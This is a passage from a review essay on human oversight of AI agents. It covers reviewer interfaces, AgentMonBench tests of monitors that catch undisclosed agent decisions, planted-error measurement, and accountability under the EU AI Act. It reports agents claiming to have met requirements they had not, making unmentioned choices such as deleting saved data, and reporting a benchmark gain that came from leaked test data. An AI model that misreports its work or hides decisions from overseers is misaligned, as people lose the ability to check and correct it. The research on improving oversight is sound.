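| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each format was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may partly explain the ranking. People using the checklist also spent more time and went back to the full log more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the text), which may explain some of the checklist's advantage.

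### A reasonable process and a wrong result

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But wrong answers often come from reasonable processes, just as good plans often failed in He and colleagues' study.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that an agent is right 80% of the time, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs where it is right and 85% of the runs where it is wrong. A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should then raise their estimate that the answer is right from 80% to only 82%. If the reviewer instead uses a check of the result that passes 95% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, a pass should raise the estimate to 93%.

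In the flight example, a flowchart would show the same steps, a search, a booking, another search and another booking, even if the agent had the wrong date. A list of requirements would draw the reviewer's attention to the date, and a list of assumptions would include economy class.

But participants also struggled when they couldn't see the process, and some found the checklist disconnected from what the agent had done. Seeing the process can also reveal steps the agent skipped. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read a review to check whether its writer had a child, which the task required. Reviewing the process is quicker and gives context. Checking the result exposes more errors, but it takes longer and depends on a complete list of requirements.

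### Faster and more confident

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the two. Their new interface linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the log and the relevant screenshot. Marks showed whether the agent had met a requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The effect sizes are again Hedges' g:

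| | Ordinary log | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (about −1.5 to 0.1) |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (about 0 to 1.9) |

With so few participants, none of these effects is certain. People found errors faster with the new interface, but the paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary log and none with the new interface.

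The rise in confidence is a problem because someone who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check again. Green check marks may have contributed to this rise. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a check mark that looked like confirmation. It would be safer to mark a requirement as met only after checking the website or file itself.

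Participants could also use the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

### Choices the agent didn't mention

The researchers wrote the lists of assumptions by hand, but a working product would need a program to do it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can find such choices in software work. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 cases:

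- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted a few requirements, usually four or five, from the description of a program whose code still follows them. The model has to find the rules that the description no longer mentions. One was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking.
- **SilentSwap:** The description is complete, but the code departs from it in five places. In one case, a program that should accept only exact matches accepts answers with a similar meaning. The model has to find all five changes.
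- **FeedbackTrace:** The model reads a real coding session that stops just before the user objects to something the agent did. It has to name the decision that the agent should have checked with the user, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup.

Sun and colleagues gave eight models either the raw material or a version organized by a conventional program. For a coding session, this program groups each request with the agent's actions and its reply, and keeps links to the original log. The table gives some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the raw material first and the organized version second:

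| Model | Missing requirements | Changed behavior | Choices users objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.26 → 0.28 |

Organizing the evidence usually helped, but no model scored much above 0.5 on the real sessions, even though the models were told that each session contained one such decision. In every failure the researchers examined in these sessions, the model had received the relevant part of the log but still named the wrong decision or described the right one incompletely.

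In practice, a monitor also has to avoid raising alerts when there is nothing to report. In a separate test on 100 sessions, half of which contained a decision worth reporting, GLM-5.3 with organized evidence raised an alert in 54% of the sessions that needed one and 16% of those that didn't. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rates were 94% and 84%, respectively. If one session in ten contained a decision worth reporting, 27% of GLM's alerts and 11% of Luna's would be justified. Users would probably soon ignore Luna's alerts.

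These scores may understate what current models can do, because all eight ran with reasoning turned off or set low. The real sessions may also be unrepresentative, since they include only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. Two language models graded most of the answers, and one was noticeably stricter than the other on some measures. The benchmark tests only the monitors, so it doesn't show whether the alerts help people make better decisions.

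The researchers also ran OpenAI's Codex agent on five research tasks, with and without mandatory reviews that used the organized evidence. In one task, a candidate model had trained on 80 extra examples, eight of which came from the data used to score it. Without the reviews, Codex adopted this model and reported a gain of 3.3 percentage points. With them, it found the leak, told the user and kept the original model. The results were similarly good on the other four tasks, but each comparison used one run per condition on a task known to contain a problem. The researchers also didn't test the reviews without the organized evidence, so it is unclear how much the evidence contributed.

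### Asking the reviewer to do more

Other measures change what the reviewer does, or what they can see and change before the agent acts. The evidence for them varies:

| Measure | Have people tried it with agents? |
|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's | No, only with AI advice |
| Questioning the assumptions of a plan | With AI plans for writing tasks, but not with an agent that acts |
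| Writing one's own tests | Yes, but only by choice |
| Planting errors to measure the repair rate | Yes |
| Previewing the action each step will cause | Only as part of larger systems |
| Editing the plan during execution | Yes |

### Judging first

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because a reviewer who has read the machine's verdict is more likely to share its mistakes. The paper contains no experiment, but it cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing functions (designs that make people think before they can go on) reduced overreliance on AI advice.

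Recording a judgment first may be a disadvantage when the AI is better than the person. In four of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians who had recorded a diagnosis first mostly kept their own mistakes when the AI was right. The method also takes a lot of work with agents, since judging a long task independently may mean doing much of it. Writing down the requirements before reading the plan would take less work, but none of these studies tested that.

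Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts shown to people after they had seen the AI's work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

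People who named assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who considered "what if" questions, but their difference from the control group was not significant. The abstract's conclusion that naming assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore weaker than it sounds. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups' accuracy in reverse order. It gives the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. It also reverses the finding that people were less accurate on the tasks with errors. Perhaps the researchers accidentally modelled inaccurate feedback, in which case people who named assumptions were more accurate than the control group. As published, the results don't show whether the prompt helps.

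### Tests the reviewer writes

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent defect had nearly always run a relevant test first. AgentMonBench shows that such tests can exist even when the usual ones pass. Each of SilentSwap's 500 changes passed all of the program's existing tests but failed a test written for the behavior that had changed. However, the model that wrote those tests had also made the changes, whereas a reviewer has to guess which behavior to test.

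Ghanem's reason for not leaving the tests to the agent is that tests written by the same process as the code share its assumptions. If an agent misreads "tomorrow night", its test will expect the wrong date too. Reviewers would therefore do better to write their own tests from the original request before reading the agent's tests. But people in the coding experiment chose whether to write tests, and those who did may have caught more errors because they were more careful. To tell whether writing tests helps, an experiment would have to randomly assign who writes them.

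### Planted errors

A company can measure a reviewer's repair rate by planting errors. Anthropic did this with agents by slipping dangerous commands into testers' sessions. *Overseeing Agents* measured detection similarly, but used errors the agent had actually made. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% for a gap of two points to 55% for a gap of four. If every objection to an error repaired it and every objection to a correct output spoiled it, this review would help only when the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

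Measuring these rates precisely takes many cases. With 50 planted errors and a true repair rate of 40%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to five points takes about 370 errors. The damage rate also has to be measured on correct work, and a reviewer would have to check roughly 750 correct results without damaging any to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 250.

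Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference as a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the agent's own errors that the reviewer misses}}{\text{share of planted errors that the reviewer misses}}$$

If a reviewer catches a larger share of planted errors than of real ones, a test with planted errors makes the reviewer look better than they are. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found this gap in automatic checks on a model that answers questions from a database. The checks stopped between 70% and 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7% of the model's real wrong answers. These studies give no comparable figure for human reviewers, and getting one would require some other way of finding the agent's real errors.

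The types of error used to test reviewers also matter. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. If people have the same weakness, a test with only wrong dates and amounts would overstate how well they notice a missing step.

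Planting errors may also make reviewers more careful. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common. When told the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. If people behave similarly, the measured repair rate will hold only while errors are still being planted.

### Seeing and changing what comes next

An action preview shows what the agent will do at a given step of the plan. In He and colleagues' currency task, a preview of step 2 would have listed a purchase but no sale, in time for the user to split the step.

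The planning interface in He and colleagues' study had a "Show Potential Actions" button, but the study didn't test it separately. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent, proposes previewing actions that are irreversible or that other people will see. Participants who didn't want to be interrupted while the agent searched files still wanted to confirm before it sent an email. The paper also notes that an agent may be unable to preview every step, because later actions depend on earlier results. For example, the agent has no flight number to show until it has searched for flights.

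Previews probably work better if users don't have to open them. *Foresee* (2026) tested previews with people who were following a procedure themselves, without an agent. Participants looked at consequences already on the screen but made little use of optional previews.

The evidence on editable plans comes from studies of agents, but it is mixed. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people built spreadsheets with an agent, both with and without a planning mode. In this mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and wrote a plan of up to seven steps. Users could edit the plan, run only the first few steps and look at the result before continuing. They preferred the planning mode and made fewer refinements after using it, but the finished spreadsheets were about equally good with and without it. The study tested all these features together, so it can't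 show what editing alone contributed.

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people could edit the messages that agents send each other, and they made 24 edits in eight sessions. They used the edits to find out what had gone wrong as well as to fix it. Some cut the task down to see whether the agents could manage the first part, and one sent the agents to a different web address.

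The strongest result still comes from Venkatesan and colleagues, whose experts fully rescued 17 of 26 failed tasks by correcting the agent as it worked. In their earlier study, all six users found marking a screenshot more precise than describing the right spot in words, but most had trouble judging whether the agent was making progress. The system therefore checks for a lack of progress and proposes a change to the plan. This can catch an agent that keeps clicking the same button, but it may miss one that is booking a flight for the wrong date, because that agent appears to be making normal progress.

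## Why involve a person when the agent is right more often?

When an agent is right more often than the person reviewing it, the errors the person catches may not justify the review, as in four of the clinical studies Campagner and colleagues analysed. But people have other reasons to be involved. The user may want something the agent doesn't know about, the decision may be the user's to make, and someone has to answer for the outcome. These reasons call for different kinds of involvement, and none requires a person to check every step.

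### Preferences the agent has not been told

Suppose an agent carries out flight bookings correctly 98% of the time, while the traveller would manage only 90% alone. The agent doesn't know which cabin the traveller wants, and its guesses are right 70% of the time. The traveller then gets the right ticket in only 69% of cases. Asking one question raises this to 98%, although the person who answers it is worse at booking flights. (The figures are invented.)

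An agent may be able to uncover a user's unstated preferences through conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences? (2025)* tested this on three tasks and found that models generally can, though their success varied a lot between tasks. GPT-4o played the users, so the result may not carry over to real people. Even when this works, the agent still has to get the information from the user.

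Some preferences don't exist until the user sees the options. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users, separates preferences that an agent can learn just by asking from "triggered" ones, which users form when the agent finds relevant information. A traveller may have no opinion about stopovers until they learn that the direct flight costs 200 euros more.

*Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping agents on simulated users who develop their preferences during the conversation. The agents were mostly good at finding products when they had the full list of preferences, but they failed to resolve incomplete preferences. Giving them the user's past ratings hardly helped, while adding full catalogue descriptions of the products under discussion helped substantially. This suggests that data about past choices can't replace showing people what is on offer, at least if real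 shoppers resemble the simulated ones.

Triggered preferences also make it harder to say that the agent is "right more often". The formula for complementary team performance can be applied only when the right answers are known, and when a decision depends on a triggered preference, there is no right answer until the user has formed a view.

Users' preferences are therefore a reason to let them state goals at the start and choose among concrete options later. The plan for the Japan trip in He and colleagues' study included such a choice, but under automatic execution the agent made it for the user. Preferences are not a reason for the user to check whether the agent copied a flight number correctly.

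### Decisions that belong to the user

If the agent could predict the user's preferences perfectly, it would not need to ask about them. But a traveller might still object that the agent was not entitled to spend 900 euros of their money without permission, even on exactly the ticket they would have chosen.

That entitlement includes the right to choose badly. If a user with a meeting next Wednesday asks for flights tomorrow, the agent should probably ask whether the date is right. If the user confirms it, the agent should book the flights, even if it has good reason to think the user will regret it.

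Experiments can show whether people who approve an action have actually decided to allow it, though not who has the right to decide. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved an obviously dangerous command that they would presumably have rejected if they had thought about it. People's right to decide is therefore a reason to ask them for a few approvals that they will notice, such as for large payments or messages sent in their name. They can also exercise that right by giving standing permission, for example to book anything under 300 euros.

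Who gives the approval also matters. The participants in He and colleagues' study were spending other people's imaginary money, so their approval had no authority of this kind. A hired reviewer has only the authority that the employer or customer has delegated.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) work out how someone could keep authority over an agent without approving its actions one by one. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining unimportant requests. Reviewing 40 messages an hour at 30 seconds each would take her 20 minutes of every hour. If she looked only at overall patterns, she would save time but might discover a breach of confidentiality too late.

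Their solution has three stages:

1. Before the agent starts, she writes down rules, limits, values and the conditions under which it must hand a matter to her.
2. The agent works on its own within those rules.
3. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the rules.

The values need to be written down because an agent can serve the immediate purpose of an action and still defeat a broader one. For example, it might answer a journalist promptly and politely but reveal unpublished results. A human assistant would learn about confidentiality through training and conversation, and a manager could check that they understood why it mattered. Baum and colleagues argue that we can't rely on an AI agent to learn this way, or on a manager being able to check its understanding.

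This is a philosophical proposal, and its first stage is likely to be the hardest. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already struggled to know how much detail an agent needed. Nor can anyone write down a triggered preference in advance, although a rule could require the agent to ask when it finds an unexpected trade-off.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

When an agent harms somebody, that person may want an explanation, an apology or compensation. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever set the agent to work is answerable for what it does because they had the chance to take precautions. This means they owe others an account of what happened, even if they were not at fault. The fault may lie in the rules, in how someone translated them for the agent, in the agent's failure to follow them or in the later inspection, and different people may be responsible for each.

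On this view, accountability requires someone to authorise the agent's use, set its limits and inspect the results. That person doesn't need to watch every action, just as a restaurant owner doesn't need to taste every meal to be responsible for it. But they must understand what the agent can do and have a real opportunity to limit it.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when an AI limits their choices. The 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times, and each time they had seven seconds to pick an action. The screen showed six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or disabled some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available.

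Participants with a single option made more accurate decisions than the others but felt less responsible for a crash. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, and were no more accurate. The single-option group did not hold the developer any more responsible than the other groups did. They could also reject every action, but did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions.

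The results suggest a trade-off between accuracy and felt responsibility, but people can feel responsible for outcomes they couldn't control. They answered the questions just after a last round in which every action led to a crash, so those with six options had no more control over that crash than those with one. Those with six options had also made more genuine mistakes earlier, which may have raised their ratings. A designer could exploit this by offering a choice that makes people feel responsible without letting them prevent anything. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that they shouldn't count as oversight.

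### When the overseer takes the blame

Critics argue that this already happens when governments use algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, requiring oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts responsibility for errors from the agency's leaders and the vendor to a frontline worker who had little control. One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a facial recognition error.

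Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) restate the objection for current AI in *Humanwashing*. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it implies safety without showing that the human has any effect. They recommend asking who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether it makes a difference. They also note that some legal protections cover only fully automated decisions, so companies have an incentive to add a person in name only.

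Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose AI makes the problem worse. When a police tool produced only a risk score, the line between the tool's contribution and the officer's judgment was fairly clear. A language model can do the analysis itself, so the officer who signs it off may be judging a case that the model has already framed. They recommend that police stop using such models operationally until there is adequate evidence about them. But Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says US policymakers are moving towards human review as the default safeguard.

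The objection is convincing when a person's presence is treated as proof of safety. It is much weaker when the person is involved because the decision depends on their preference or needs their authority. A traveller who chooses a cabin, for example, is stating a preference rather than vouching for the agent, and nobody will blame them for the agent's other mistakes.

### Making oversight a duty that can be tested

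Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight can be symbolic and that overseers can become scapegoats. Their reply is to specify what effective oversight requires. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and list five preconditions. The currency order in He and colleagues' study, in which the unedited plan put two transactions in one step, shows how the list can locate a failure:

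| Precondition | Question | Supervisors of the unedited currency plan |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Is the relevant evidence available in time? | The missing sale became obvious only after the agent had acted |
| Detection | Does the overseer notice it? | 44% said afterwards that they distrusted the outcome |
| Interpretation | Does the overseer understand what it means? | Unclear, since distrust doesn't show that they knew the cause |
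| Capability | Does the overseer have the skill and authority to act? | They could correct or replace the agent's actions |
| Feasibility | Is there an intervention that would work? | They could not add the missing step |

It would be unfair to blame these supervisors for the missing sale, because the interface gave them no straightforward way to add it.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who monitors what, when they should intervene and what authority they have. It covers people who oversee single outputs, look for patterns over time or enforce rules. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared the oversight role in a way that might let each rely on the other.

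Filling in a template can expose a badly designed role, but it doesn't show that a well-designed one prevents harm. The researchers report no measurement of whether it does, and they acknowledge that compliance with the duty is hard to test. One way to test it would be to set a target, such as stopping at least half of planted dangerous commands, and compare the harm with and without the overseer. Anthropic's testers would have fallen far short of that target.

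With a test like this, the two sides are closer than they seem. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before adoption. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight isn't achievable, while Green's position is that the agency shouldn't then use human oversight to justify the system.

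### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under European law, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

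The areas of use include education, employment and border control, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, but one that books a private trip would not.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify several weaknesses in the Act's provision on automation bias. It requires the company that provides an AI system to enable awareness of the bias, but doesn't require anyone to prevent it. The bias also arises in the organisation that uses the system, not in the company that provides it, and depends partly on workload and motivation there. The organisation using the system has a separate duty to appoint competent overseers. The provision is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on the AI often requires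 knowing what an unbiased person would have decided.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed recommendations despite their training. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on the bias. Those standards could also require providers to measure how many errors overseers catch. Otherwise, a provider might claim that an on-screen warning fulfills the awareness duty.
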